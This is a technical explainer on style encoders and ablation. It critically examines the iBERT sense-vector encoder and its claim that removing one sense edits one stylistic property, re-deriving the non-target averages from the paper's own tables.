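# Ablating style directions in neural text encoders: does removing one learned feature remove one stylistic property?

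## Text encoders, style and the idea of an ablation

A text encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers called the text's embedding. Most encoders place texts with similar meanings close together, which makes them useful for search. Style encoders, a smaller group, place texts close together when their authors write alike, regardless of topic. Researchers use them to check whether two documents have the same author, detect machine-written text, and guide programs that rewrite a text in another style.

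The numbers in an embedding are unlabeled, so one way to find out what a part of it does is ablation, which means removing the part and observing what changes. Suppose that after a removal, sarcastic sentences are no longer separated from sincere ones, but formal and informal sentences are as far apart as before. This is some evidence that the removed part represents sarcasm. It is uncertain whether trained encoders contain parts this specific to one property, and the answer depends a good deal on how one measures the separation between groups of sentences.

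### Embeddings, distances and probes

An encoder first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A stack of layers then mixes each token's vector with those of its neighbours, so that "dr" in a sentence about a haircut gets a different vector from "dr" in a street address. Finally, pooling combines the token vectors into a single vector for the whole text, often by averaging them.

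Researchers usually compare two embeddings *a* and *b* by their cosine distance, 1 − cos(*a*, *b*), where cos(*a*, *b*) is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. This distance depends only on the vectors' directions. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

For groups of texts there is the centroid, the average of the group's embeddings. Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025), in *iBERT*, the description of an encoder built from separable sense vectors, measure how far a set *A* of embeddings lies from a centroid μ by averaging the cosine distances:

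d(*A*, μ) = (1/|*A*|) Σ (1 − cos(*a*, μ)), summed over every *a* in *A*.

If *A* contains sarcastic sentences and μ is the centroid of non-sarcastic ones, d measures how well the encoder separates the two. Sarcastic and non-sarcastic form a style pair, meaning two opposite values of one stylistic property.

Comparing centroids can miss differences between groups. Two groups can have nearly identical centroids and still be easy to tell apart if they differ slightly but consistently in a direction where the embeddings otherwise vary little. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the embeddings while the encoder stays fixed, detects such differences. A linear probe computes *w*·*x* + *b* for an embedding *x*, with weights *w* and an offset *b* fitted to labelled examples, and predicts "sarcastic" if the result is positive. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) fit such probes by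 logistic regression in *STEB*, a benchmark for style encoders. If a linear probe does clearly better than chance on texts it was not trained on, the embeddings contain information about the property in a form that a linear classifier can use.

### Style and content

The same message can be written in different styles. Instead of "I do not think the doctor will see you today", someone in a hurry might type "i dont think the doctor will see u today", an angry receptionist might write the sentence in capitals, and a letter from the clinic might read "It appears unlikely that the physician will be available today." *Does It Capture STEL?* (Wegmann and Nguyen, 2021) uses style in this broad sense, to mean how someone says something as opposed to what they say. *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style* (Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues, 2026) defines a style more strictly, as the distinctive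 patterns in the language of some object of study, such as a person, a group or a genre. It adds that these patterns "should not chiefly measure, but can correlate with, semantic meaning".

Style can vary with topic. People speak more formally in a job interview than in a bar, and they also talk about different things. Wegmann and Nguyen point out that a model might therefore predict style well without using any stylistic features, by rating every text about jobs as formal and every text about drinks as informal.

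Better data can reduce this sort of confusion, but some researchers doubt that it can eliminate the problem. Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023), in *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, call the automatic separation of an author's style from content a "longstanding and possibly insurmountable problem". Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, treat it as an open question and cite two discouraging results. Mikros and Argiri found that many of the style measures they examined correlated with topic, though in theory they should be topic-neutral. Jafaritazehjani and colleagues found it difficult to transfer style from one text to another while preserving the content.

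The doubt is stronger for some properties than for others. Putting a sentence in capitals doesn't change its words, but making it sarcastic changes what the writer means, so an ablation that removed every trace of sarcasm would presumably have to remove some content too.

### Training on triplets

Researchers commonly train style encoders on triplets. Each triplet has an anchor text *a*, a positive *p* that should share the anchor's style, and a negative *n* that should not. Writing *f* for the encoder, the triplet loss is

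L = max(0, ‖f(*a*) − f(*p*)‖² − ‖f(*a*) − f(*n*)‖² + α).

Training adjusts the encoder to make the loss L small. L reaches zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin α. The formula has no term for style, so the encoder can use any cue that distinguishes positives from negatives. What it learns therefore depends on how its makers choose the positives and negatives.

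The easiest option is to use authorship as a proxy for style. In *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder, LUAR, on comments by a million Reddit users. They trained it to give two collections of comments a higher cosine similarity if the same person wrote both. Their loss compares each collection with a whole batch of others, and the triplet loss is a special case of it. The main training objective does not control for topic, so the encoder can recognise a user who writes only about fishing by topic rather than style.

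In Rivera Soto and colleagues' transfer experiments, a version trained on Amazon reviews ranked the right author among its top eight candidates 83% of the time on Amazon, but only 24% of the time on Reddit. The version trained on Reddit transferred much better. On Amazon reviews and fan fiction, it reached more than 80% of the score of encoders trained on those sites. They attribute this partly to the number of authors and partly to the wider range of topics that Reddit users write about, which makes topic less useful for identifying the writer.

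Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, kept the author labels and made the negatives harder. Each negative was a comment by a different person in the same Reddit conversation as the anchor, so topic alone should no longer be enough to tell the positive from the negative. The positive was any other comment by the anchor's author. They hoped it would be on a different topic, and accounts of this work often say it was, but 27% of positives in the training set came from the anchor's own conversation. Drawing the negative from the same conversation also doesn't remove every content cue. Wegmann and colleagues note that if one comment mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", the two very probably have different authors.

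Still, the encoder picked up some features of style. When about 15,000 comments were sorted into seven clusters by embedding, 97% of the comments in one cluster lacked a final punctuation mark, compared with an average of 37% in the other clusters. Another cluster grouped comments with curly apostrophes.

In *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) no longer relied on author labels alone for triplets. They picked 40 stylistic features, from emoji and capital letters to sarcasm and the active voice, and had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of sentences for each. The sentences in each pair are near-exact paraphrases, but one shows the feature and the other lacks it, or has less of it where full removal is impossible (for example, it is hard to keep writing English without articles). The dataset is called SynthSTEL, though the iBERT paper calls it StyleSynth. Human annotators checked the labels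 and found them correct 92% of the time.

In a triplet for the active voice, the anchor might be a sentence in which someone adores a leather handbag. The positive is another active sentence, about rising temperatures and tropical disease, and the negative is a passive paraphrase of the anchor. An encoder that grouped sentences by topic would place the two handbag sentences close together, which would increase its loss. In half of the roughly 320,000 triplets, the negative is a paraphrase of the anchor. In the other half, it also differs in content, so that the encoder does not merely learn to tell paraphrases apart. Patel and colleagues trained one version on these triplets alone and another on an even mixture of them and the Reddit triplets of 2022.

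Synthetic pairs are much better suited to ablating a style than author labels, which group many habits together without identifying any of them. Each synthetic pair is labelled with one property and has sentences at both ends of it, as needed to compute centroids or fit a probe. But the pairs do not perfectly control for other properties. Turning a sentence passive usually adds a "was" and a "by", and function words and prepositions are also among the 40 features. GPT-4 produced some repetitive patterns too, which an encoder could learn in place of the property.

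### STEL and STEL-or-Content

STEL, a test that Wegmann and Nguyen introduced, checks whether an encoder can detect a difference in style when content doesn't help. Each task has two anchor sentences that paraphrase each other in opposite styles, and two further sentences, on an unrelated subject, that do the same. The encoder has to match each further sentence to the anchor in the same style. For example, if the anchors are "r u a fan of them or something?" and the more formal "Are you one of their fans?", the further sentences might be "Oh yea and that young dr got a bad haircut" and a politer paraphrase of it. The right answer pairs the "r u" sentence with the "Oh yea" sentence. The original test has 1,830 such tasks, covering formal versus informal language, complex versus simple language, contractions, and the replacement of letters by numbers ("d00d"). Guessing gives an accuracy of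 0.5.

Wegmann and colleagues introduced the harder form, STEL-or-Content. It keeps only one anchor, such as "r u a fan of them or something?", and offers two sentences to match with it. The informal haircut sentence shares the anchor's style, while "Are you one of their fans?" shares its meaning. The correct choice is the haircut sentence, which the encoder picks only if it gives style more weight than content.

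Patel and colleagues ran both tests on several encoders, with emoji use as a fifth property. The average accuracies were:

| Encoder | STEL | STEL-or-Content |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, with no style training | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| LUAR | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Wegmann and colleagues' encoder of 2022 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| StyleDistance, mixed data | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| StyleDistance, synthetic data only | 0.76 | 0.31 |

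RoBERTa, the general-purpose language model in the first row, solves nine STEL tasks in ten, so its embeddings hold information about style. Yet when style competes with content, it picks the paraphrase 19 times in 20. Encoders trained on style choose it over content more often, but even the best average in the table is well below 0.5. The test is hard because the wrong answer often shares most of its words with the anchor. The averages also hide large differences between features. The mixed StyleDistance encoder, for example, scores 0.72 on formality and 0.12 on number substitution. Wegmann and colleagues warn against relying on the score alone, because an encoder that only pushed paraphrases apart would do well on it.

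Anand and colleagues also report results under the names "STEL" and "SoC", but for their own classification tasks, so those figures cannot be compared with the ones above.

### Removing part of an embedding

An ablation removes a component, which can be any separable part of an embedding, such as a sense vector built into the encoder, a latent of a sparse autoencoder, or a direction in the embedding space fitted with labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds a vector from a few of its thousands of features, called latents. There are three usual ways to remove a component.

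Where the embedding is a sum of components, *x* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₖ, the simplest is to set one of them to zero:

x' = x − cᵢ.

This is easy to carry out, but zero may be a value that the component never takes on real text, and the result can then lie in a region where no ordinary embedding falls. Mean ablation avoids an extreme value by putting the component's average over many texts, c̄ᵢ, in its place:

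x' = x − cᵢ + c̄ᵢ.

Either way, the component no longer differs from text to text. The two results differ by the same constant vector c̄ᵢ for every text, so straight-line distances between texts are identical under both methods. Cosine distances can differ between the methods because they depend on where the origin lies.

A direction calls for projection. Let *v* be a vector of length 1 that points along the direction. The dot product *v*·*x* is the amount of *x* that lies along *v*, and subtracting that amount leaves the rest:

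x' = x − (v·x)v.

For example, if x = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then v·x = 2 and x' = (2, 1) − 2(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of v and x' is 0, so x' has no component along v, and a second projection would change nothing. If v is one of the coordinate axes, projection is the same as setting the coordinate along v to zero.

A probe can show that an embedding contains a property, but ablation is needed to show what depends on it. A probe's weights can amplify even a tiny signal. Suppose one coordinate is +0.01 for texts with emoji and −0.01 for texts without, while the rest of the vector has a length of about 1. A probe can multiply that coordinate by a thousand and read emoji use without error. But two texts that differ only in that coordinate have a cosine distance of about 0.0002, which hardly affects comparisons of ordinary texts, since those differ in many ways. Ablating the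 coordinate would therefore affect almost nothing except the probe.

"Depends" has to refer to some use of the embedding. An encoder's computation ends with the embedding, so a researcher must choose the use, which could be measuring distances between centroids, testing accuracy on STEL, searching for an author's other texts, or applying a newly trained probe. A component can matter a great deal for one of these uses and be irrelevant to another.

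An ablation can go wrong in two ways. It may leave residual information, so that the target style, the one it was meant to remove, can still be detected in the remaining vector. For example, if an encoder records capital letters in two places and the researcher deletes one, a probe can still read them from the other. An ablation may also cause collateral change by altering non-target styles or the content. For example, a component that separates sarcastic from sincere sentences may also separate funny from serious ones, so deleting it blurs both distinctions.

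Residual information and collateral change need separate measurements because it is trivial to avoid either one alone. Setting the entire embedding to zero leaves no residual information, and leaving it unchanged causes no collateral change.

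## An encoder built from separable sense vectors

A researcher can set one term of an embedding to zero only if the embedding is a sum of known terms. Ordinary encoders don't produce such a sum because their layers mix the token vectors nonlinearly, so the effect of changing one token's vector depends on the rest of the sentence. Anand and colleagues designed iBERT, posted in October 2025 and published in March 2026, to avoid this problem. Its output is a weighted sum of eight parts, and a researcher can delete any of them.

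### The Backpack language model

The design comes from a model that predicts the next word of a text. In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) wanted to edit a word once and have the edit work the same way in every context. In one of their examples, a language model favours "he" after "The CEO believes that". The bias seems to come from "CEO", because replacing it with "nurse" makes the model favour "she".

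A Backpack has several sense vectors for each token in its vocabulary, 16 in most of the experiments. These vectors are the same in every sentence. A transformer uses the text only to compute a non-negative weight for each sense vector. The model then takes the weighted sum of the sense vectors of all tokens so far, and a linear map turns this sum into a score for each possible next word. A given sense vector therefore always changes the scores in the same direction, and context affects only the size of the change.

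A word's sense vectors favour different next words and do not correspond to its dictionary senses. For "science", one sense vector favours "fiction" and "denial", another "replication" and "citation", and a third "settled". The same sense number often has a similar role across words, although training does not assign these roles. Sense 12 favours related words for almost any token, and sense 7 favours words associated with names, such as "iCloud" for "Apple". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the roles are consistent because one shared network computes all the sense vectors.

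Because of this structure, the Backpack needed 170 million parameters to predict web text as well as a transformer with 124 million, and it did worse on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%).

Hewitt and colleagues also tried removing a sense. They noticed that sense 10 of many profession nouns favours the stereotyped pronoun. To measure the bias, they gave the model prompts such as "My CEO said that" and divided the probability of the likelier pronoun, "he" or "she", by the probability of the other. An unbiased model would score 1, and the Backpack averaged 4.34. Setting sense 10 of the profession word to zero lowered the ratio to 2.88, and tuning how much of it to remove for each profession lowered the ratio to 2.16.

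For comparison, they took an ordinary transformer and projected the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she" out of the profession word's vector. This lowered the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. Removing a sense from the Backpack worked much better, but more than half of its ratio's excess over 1 remained, so the model must also have got gender cues from elsewhere. The ratio covers only two pronouns, so it doesn't measure whether the removal changed predictions unrelated to gender.

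Hewitt and colleagues write that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, adding that "we believe no architecture is." Anand and colleagues, however, describe iBERT's embeddings as "inherently interpretable".

### From tokens to one embedding

iBERT applies the Backpack idea to an encoder, which reads the whole sentence at once. It uses *k* = 8 senses, numbered 0 to 7, and each sense vector has 768 numbers.

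Each token *x*ⱼ first gets its usual starting vector. A feed-forward network shared by all tokens turns this into eight sense vectors, c(*x*ⱼ)₀ to c(*x*ⱼ)₇. This step doesn't use context, so "dr" has the same eight sense vectors in a sentence about a haircut as in a street address.

Meanwhile, a transformer computes a contextual vector for every token. For each sense ℓ, iBERT compares the contextual vectors at positions *i* and *j* and converts the results into attention weights α(ℓ, *i*, *j*). Such a weight sets how much sense ℓ of token *j* contributes to the output at position *i*. With *n* tokens in the sentence, the output is

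oᵢ = Σⱼ Σ_ℓ α(ℓ, i, j) · c(xⱼ)_ℓ, summed over all *n* tokens and all eight senses.

Summing over the tokens alone gives the part that comes from a single sense:

oᵢ^(ℓ) = Σⱼ α(ℓ, i, j) · c(xⱼ)_ℓ.

The output oᵢ is the sum of eight such parts.

Anand and colleagues call this a "sparse" and "convex" mixture, but neither word fits the formula well. Their architecture diagram shows a separate softmax for each sense. A softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, so the weights for all eight senses add up to 8, whereas those of a convex mixture add up to 1. Softmax weights are also never exactly zero, which matters more for ablation because every token contributes something to every sense, and attention cannot switch a sense off for a particular text.

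The weights also depend on the whole sentence, so they can carry information that no single token has. Sarcasm, for example, could affect which tokens get the most weight in any of the eight senses.

Pooling then turns the token outputs into one embedding *s*. Anand and colleagues trained three variants:

- **v1** averages the outputs oᵢ over all tokens, so all eight senses count equally.
- **v2** measures the total size of each sense in the text, S_ℓ = Σᵢ ‖oᵢ^(ℓ)‖, keeps only the largest sense and averages its parts over the tokens.
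- **v3** keeps all eight senses but gives the larger ones more weight:

s = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_ℓ π_ℓ · oᵢ^(ℓ), where π_ℓ = exp(S_ℓ/τ) / Σₘ exp(Sₘ/τ).

The setting τ controls how strongly v3 favours the largest sense. With only two senses, of sizes 30 and 20, the larger would get 99.995% of the weight at τ = 1 and 73% at τ = 10. As τ approaches zero, v3 turns into v2. As τ grows without limit, v3 turns into v1, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect cosine distances. Anand and colleagues trained versions with τ = 1 and τ = 10. They call the τ = 10 version "peaked", although by their formula it is the flatter of the two.

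In the v3 formula, S_ℓ is a sum over tokens, so longer texts tend to have larger gaps in S_ℓ between senses and a sharper choice among them at the same τ. The weights π_ℓ sum to 1, so if one sense shrinks, the others gain weight. Setting a sense to zero before this normalization therefore rescales the other seven, while subtracting it from the finished embedding leaves them unchanged.

### Training and benchmark scores

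Anand and colleagues trained iBERT in two stages. In the first, the model learned to predict hidden words in a 750-billion-token slice of FineWeb, a corpus of web text. They describe this training as "from scratch", but write in their appendix that the encoder weights came from ModernBERT, which other researchers had already trained. The second stage used 50,000 of Patel and colleagues' synthetic triplets, 40,000 of the Reddit triplets with author labels, or both. The anchor and the positive shared the pooling weights π_ℓ, which encourages texts in the same style to use the same senses.

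As a baseline, they put a standard BERT encoder through the same two stages. It has 150 million parameters and iBERT has 171 million. After the first stage, iBERT was slightly worse at predicting hidden words, with a final loss of 1.34 against 1.22 for the versions that read up to 128 tokens. The table gives the average scores of these versions over five training runs, in percent:

| Encoder | STEL, synthetic triplets | SoC, synthetic triplets | STEL, author labels | SoC, author labels |
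|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 31.6 | 91.5 | 27.1 | 27.5 |
| iBERT v1 | 37.5 | 92.3 | 28.5 | 8.0 |
| iBERT v2 | 28.5 | 88.7 | 25.9 | 6.7 |
| iBERT v3, τ = 1 | 38.3 | 92.8 | 28.1 | 7.4 |
| iBERT v3, τ = 10 | 38.1 | 92.5 | 28.5 | 7.3 |

Here "STEL" is the accuracy of sorting sentences into style classes, 40 from the synthetic data and five from the original STEL test. With synthetic triplets, the best iBERT scores 38.3 and BERT 31.6. The weighting of senses explains little of this lead, since plain averaging scores almost as high and is the best variant among the 512-token versions, at 38.9. The lead may come from having several senses or from the extra 22 million parameters. The experiments cannot distinguish these explanations because all the iBERT models have eight senses.

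The "SoC" scores are harder to interpret. In the usual STEL-or-Content test, an encoder chooses between a sentence that shares the anchor's style and one that shares its meaning. Anand and colleagues instead describe SoC as the accuracy of telling apart the two ends of a style pair, such as formal and informal.

That description doesn't fit the results with author labels, where iBERT drops to about 8 and BERT to 27.5. A classifier that has learned nothing about two equally common classes gets about 50% right. One that gets 8% right has learned a lot about them, because swapping its answers would make it 92% accurate. In the usual test, though, very low scores are normal, because an encoder can consistently prefer the paraphrase. Patel and colleagues built STEL-or-Content tasks from their synthetic pairs and measured an accuracy of 25%, close to BERT's 27.5, for Wegmann and colleagues' encoder,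 which had also learned from author labels. I therefore suspect that SoC is the usual test, or something very like it.

If so, Anand and colleagues' explanation for the collapse is probably wrong. They suggest that BERT stays ahead because it uses topic as a proxy for style, while iBERT separates the two. But an encoder that relies on content loses points in the usual test. On this reading, the iBERT models trained on author labels rely on content more than BERT does, since they pick the paraphrase more than nine times in ten.

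On either reading, building an encoder from separate sense vectors is not enough to make it organise texts by style. Anand and colleagues agree that the architecture needs training data with clear style labels to produce useful senses. Their analysis of individual senses uses v3 with τ = 10.

### Which sense represents which style?

Anand and colleagues scored each sense on all 40 synthetic style pairs, then grouped 21 of the pairs by sense:

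| Sense | Style pairs assigned to it | Their name for the theme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | emojis, conjunctions, personal pronouns | surface-level markers |
| 1 | all upper case, text emojis, word length, number substitution | orthographic and visual style |
| 2 | humour, sarcasm, metaphor, offensiveness | affect and expressive tone |
| 3 | all lower case, misspellings | textual correctness and noise |
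| 4 | function words, nominalizations | functional grammar |
| 5 | active or passive voice, contractions | syntactic voice and register |
| 6 | pronouns, common verbs | pronoun and verbal focus |
| 7 | determiners, certainty | grammatical commitment |

The scores behind this apparent division of labour are much less clear-cut. Anand and colleagues call them "probing activations" but do not define the term. All of them are multiples of 1/180 (0.9389, for example, is 169/180), so they look like accuracies over 180 test items. Patel and colleagues' test set contains ten sentence pairs per style, and matching each pair with the nine others in two ways would give 10 × 9 × 2 = 180 items. I will treat the scores as accuracies below, but this is also an inference.

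Some of the scores are:

| Style pair | Assigned sense | Score of that sense | Lowest score of any sense | Highest score of any sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0 | 0.939 | 0.922 (sense 2) | 0.939 (six senses) |
| All upper case | 1 | 0.944 | 0.917 (sense 6) | 0.944 (sense 1) |
| Number substitution | 1 | 0.911 | 0.911 (sense 1) | 0.939 (sense 2) |
| Sarcasm | 2 | 0.817 | 0.728 (senses 1, 3, 7) | 0.817 (sense 2) |
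| All lower case | 3 | 0.844 | 0.761 (sense 1) | 0.983 (senses 6, 7) |
| Misspellings | 3 | 0.889 | 0.839 (sense 2) | 0.911 (sense 6) |
| Contractions | 5 | 0.700 | 0.578 (sense 1) | 0.833 (sense 6) |

Emoji use can be read from every sense, with scores between 0.92 and 0.94. Six senses tie for first, and the worst gets only three fewer of the 180 items right, so calling sense 0 the emoji sense is close to arbitrary.

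Anand and colleagues write that every listed pair is assigned to its highest-scoring sense. This is false for four of the 21 pairs: lower case, misspellings, contractions and number substitution. The worst mismatch is lower case, which they assign to sense 3, the second-lowest scoring of the eight. When they plot the effect of ablation on lower case, they remove sense 7 instead. They assign number substitution to its lowest-scoring sense, though the scores for that style are close together.

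Of the other 17 pairs, six are ties, and some of the remaining eleven are decided by a single test item. Sense 1 beats sense 5 on upper case by 170 items to 169, and sense 4 wins on function words by 128 to 127. Differences this small could easily reverse with another set of test sentences.

The grouping method may explain some of the mismatches. Anand and colleagues found the best sense for each style, then applied an unspecified "combinatorial optimization". Sense 3 has the outright highest score for only one of the 40 pairs, the frequency of prepositions, and that pair isn't in their grouping. If the optimisation had to give every sense at least two styles, it would have had to take some for sense 3 from other senses.

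The themes also suggest more differences between senses than the scores support. Senses 3 and 5 have different themes, textual correctness and syntactic voice, but their scores differ by at most 0.034 across the 40 pairs. They could still use different cues to reach similar accuracy, but the scores are no evidence that one specialises in correctness and the other in voice.

Sense 2 provides the best evidence of specialisation. It has the highest score for humour, sarcasm, metaphor, offensiveness, politeness and positive versus negative sentiment, and one sense is unlikely to come first on so many related properties by luck. However, the other seven senses still score between 0.73 and 0.79 on sarcasm, so that property is not confined to sense 2.

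### What the overlap implies for ablation

Overlap between the senses is to be expected, given how iBERT computes them. An emoji is usually one token or a few, and all eight sense vectors of a token come from the same starting vector. Each sense then gives that token some positive weight. The training loss depends only on the finished embedding, so it doesn't penalise the senses for all recording the same emoji.

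Hewitt and colleagues argue that training should at least make a Backpack's sense vectors linearly independent, since otherwise extra senses would not improve the model's predictions. But linearly independent vectors can still share information. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are linearly independent, and both have a 1 in the first coordinate.

The scores suggest, before any ablation, that removing one sense from iBERT will leave residual information about many styles. If all eight senses contributed equally to the gap between the centroids of texts with and without emojis, deleting one while keeping the weights of the others fixed would leave seven eighths of the gap. Even if sense 0 contributed most of the gap, a probe could probably still detect emoji use from the other seven. Removing every sense that carries the property would mean deleting the entire embedding.

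Overlap also means that deleting one sense is likely to change several stylistic properties. Sense 7, which Anand and colleagues associate with determiners and certainty, scores 0.98 on lower case, 0.94 on emojis, 0.91 on misspellings and 0.83 on contractions. Deleting it would remove part of the signal for all four.

Like any probe's accuracy, the scores do not measure how large each sense's contribution is, so they cannot predict how far an ablation will move the embeddings. For example, deleting sense 3 could bring lower-case sentences much closer to normally capitalised ones, even though a classifier could still tell them apart almost perfectly using senses 6 and 7.

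## Removing one sense: the experiment and what its numbers show

Anand and colleagues removed one sense of iBERT at a time and encoded the same sentences again to find out how much each sense contributes to a sentence's position. They conclude that removing a sense edits the styles assigned to it "without disrupting unrelated attributes". For most senses, the removal does edit the assigned styles. But the claim that unrelated attributes aren't disrupted relies on an average that hides large changes, and on a measure that doesn't test whether the encoder can still tell other styles apart.

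### The procedure

Suppose the target style *x* is the use of text emojis such as ":-D". The experiment then has four steps:

1. Take the sense with the highest score for text emojis, which is sense 1.
2. Set its gain to zero. The gain multiplies everything the sense contributes, so sense 1 drops out of the embedding.
3. Encode the positive examples (the sentences with text emojis) again under this setting.
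4. Compare how far the positive examples lie from the centroid of the negative examples (the sentences without emojis) before and after the removal.

Let P be the embeddings of the positive examples before the removal, P′ their embeddings after it, and μ_x the centroid of the negative examples. With d as the average cosine distance to a centroid, the reduction for the target style is

Δ_x = (d(P, μ_x) − d(P′, μ_x)) / d(P, μ_x).

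If the distance falls from 0.80 to 0.20, Δ_x is 75%. It reaches 100% only if every positive example then points in exactly the centroid's direction. It is negative if the examples move away from the centroid.

To look for collateral change, Anand and colleagues repeat the calculation for every other style *y*:

Δ_y = (d(P, μ_y) − d(P′, μ_y)) / d(P, μ_y).

Δ_y uses the same sentences but a different centroid. If *y* is sarcasm, for example, Δ_y measures how much closer the text-emoji sentences get to the centroid of the non-sarcastic sentences. Anand and colleagues average Δ_y over all the other styles and regard a removal as local if Δ_x is large and this average is close to zero.

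The experiment uses the same centroid before and after the removal, so the negative examples keep all eight senses and the comparison is between edited and unedited sentences. This is useful for changing the style of a single embedding. It is less informative about an encoder that has lost sense 1 for every text, because the embeddings of the negative examples would then change too.

In the v3 variant, zeroing one sense may rescale the other seven. This doesn't affect cosine distances, because all seven grow by the same factor within any one text.

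### The results and the case for locality

The table gives the results for v3 with τ = 10. Anand and colleagues chose which sense to remove using their grouping of 21 style pairs by sense, so for four of the styles the removed sense is not the one with the highest score.

| Sense removed | Target styles | Target distance, before → after | Target reduction (average Δ_x) | Non-target distance, before → after | Non-target reduction (average Δ_y) |
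|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.812 → 0.459 | 38.5% | 0.405 → 0.278 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.725 → 0.321 | 58.0% | 0.390 → 0.250 | 15.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.563 → 0.310 | 40.4% | 0.412 → 0.299 | −2.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 1.333 → 0.469 | 65.7% | 0.414 → 0.324 | −4.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.336 → 0.168 | 46.3% | 0.392 → 0.232 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.326 → 0.237 | 26.1% | 0.452 → 0.271 | 8.7% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.531 → 0.395 | 25.5% | 0.403 → 0.272 | −10.7% |
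| 7 | 2 | 0.353 → 0.328 | 7.0% | 0.488 → 0.347 | −2.6% |

The case for locality is strong, going by the two percentage columns. Removing a sense moves the positive examples closer to the negative centroid in all eight groups, by 38% on average and by nearly two thirds for sense 3. The non-target figures average less than 2%, and six of the eight are within ten points of zero. Anand and colleagues conclude that the key information about a style is "isolated within that sense".

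They support this with t-SNE plots, which show high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions and are designed to keep close neighbours together. In three examples, the positive sentences move toward the negative centroid when their sense is removed. The distance falls by 84% for text emojis (sense 1), 67% for nominalizations (sense 4) and 70% for lower case (sense 7).

The pictures would prove little if any disturbance of the embedding produced such a shift. Anand and colleagues therefore also plotted sentences in capitals after removing sense 0, which they link to conjunctions, and sense 2, which they link to sarcasm. The sentences in capitals shifted slightly but stayed well apart from the normally capitalised ones. This is a sensible check because it tests whether a style pair stays separate when the senses removed are linked to other styles. The researchers add that t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods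 better than distances, so readers should interpret the pictures qualitatively.

Anand and colleagues also note that senses 6 and 7 are exceptions to this pattern. The non-target figures for both are negative, which they interpret as harm to the separation of other styles. They suggest that these two senses encode some meaning as well as style. This would fit the styles in the two groups, since pronouns, verbs, determiners and expressions of certainty all help determine what a sentence is about or what it asserts.

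### Why the non-target averages look so small

The mean distances in the same table give different reductions. For sense 0, the average non-target reduction is 1.2%, yet the mean non-target distance falls from 0.405 to 0.278, a drop of 31%. The "from the means" columns below repeat this calculation for every sense. Anand and colleagues do not report these percentages, which are calculated here from the rounded means above.

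| Sense removed | Target reduction, from the means | Non-target reduction, from the means | Non-target reduction, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 31% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 56% | 36% | 15.2% |
| 2 | 45% | 27% | −2.2% |
| 3 | 65% | 22% | −4.3% |
| 4 | 50% | 41% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 27% | 40% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 26% | 33% | −10.7% |
| 7 | 7% | 29% | −2.6% |

By this calculation, non-target distances fall by 22% to 41%, and all eight changes are decreases. For senses 5, 6 and 7, non-target distances fall by a larger percentage than target distances do. Sense 3 still looks fairly selective, with a 65% reduction for its own styles and 22% for the others. The gap for sense 4 is only nine percentage points.

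Both sets of figures can be correct because they are averages of different things. Suppose there are only two non-target styles. The distance to the first centroid falls from 0.80 to 0.40, a 50% reduction, and the distance to the second grows from 0.02 to 0.03, a reduction of −50%. The average of the two percentages is zero, but the mean distance falls from 0.41 to 0.215, or by 48%.

More generally, the drop in the mean distance is also an average of the Δ_y values, but one that weights each style by its original distance:

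Σ d_y Δ_y / Σ d_y, where d_y = d(P, μ_y).

The reported figure weights every style equally. For sense 0, the two averages differ by 30 points, so removing it must have moved the sentences much closer to distant centroids and farther from some nearby ones.

Percentages make small increases in short distances look large. A distance can't shrink by more than 100%, but it can grow by much more than that if it starts small. One distance that rises from 0.01 to 0.05 has a Δ_y of −400%, enough to cancel eight reductions of 50%.

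This is a known problem with averaging ratios. *How not to lie with statistics*, an article about computer benchmarks, recommends the geometric mean for normalized results because the arithmetic mean leads to mistaken conclusions. In the two-style example, the geometric mean of the ratios 0.5 and 1.5 is 0.87, a reduction of 13%.

So the same two changes amount to a reduction of 0%, 13% or 48%, depending on the average. The mean distance isn't the one correct choice either, because the styles that started far away dominate it. The best remedy would be to publish Δ_y for each pair of styles. Anand and colleagues define a second measure, the largest Δ_y among the non-target styles, but their results table doesn't include it. That measure would also miss every case in which the sentences moved away from a centroid.

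### What the non-target measure tracks

As defined, Δ_y measures only where the edited sentences of style *x* end up, not whether the encoder can still separate the two ends of style pair *y*. A 31% fall in non-target distances therefore does not mean that iBERT lost 31% of its information about other styles.

The caption of the results table describes a different measure, in which the non-target columns give the distance to "the opposite style centroid" for all the other styles. This most naturally means that sarcastic sentences are compared with the centroid of the non-sarcastic ones, formal sentences with the centroid of the informal ones, and so on, before and after the removal. That would be a much better test of whether the removal also affects other styles.

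The numbers don't fit the caption, however. Senses 4 and 5 have two target styles each, with nearly the same original mean distance (0.336 and 0.326). If the non-target columns averaged over all the remaining styles, as the caption describes, both original averages would come from the same total minus nearly the same amount, and with 40 styles in all they would differ by less than 0.001. In the table they are 0.392 and 0.452. This difference is possible under the formula, which uses a different set of sentences for each sense, so the table almost certainly reports what the formula describes.

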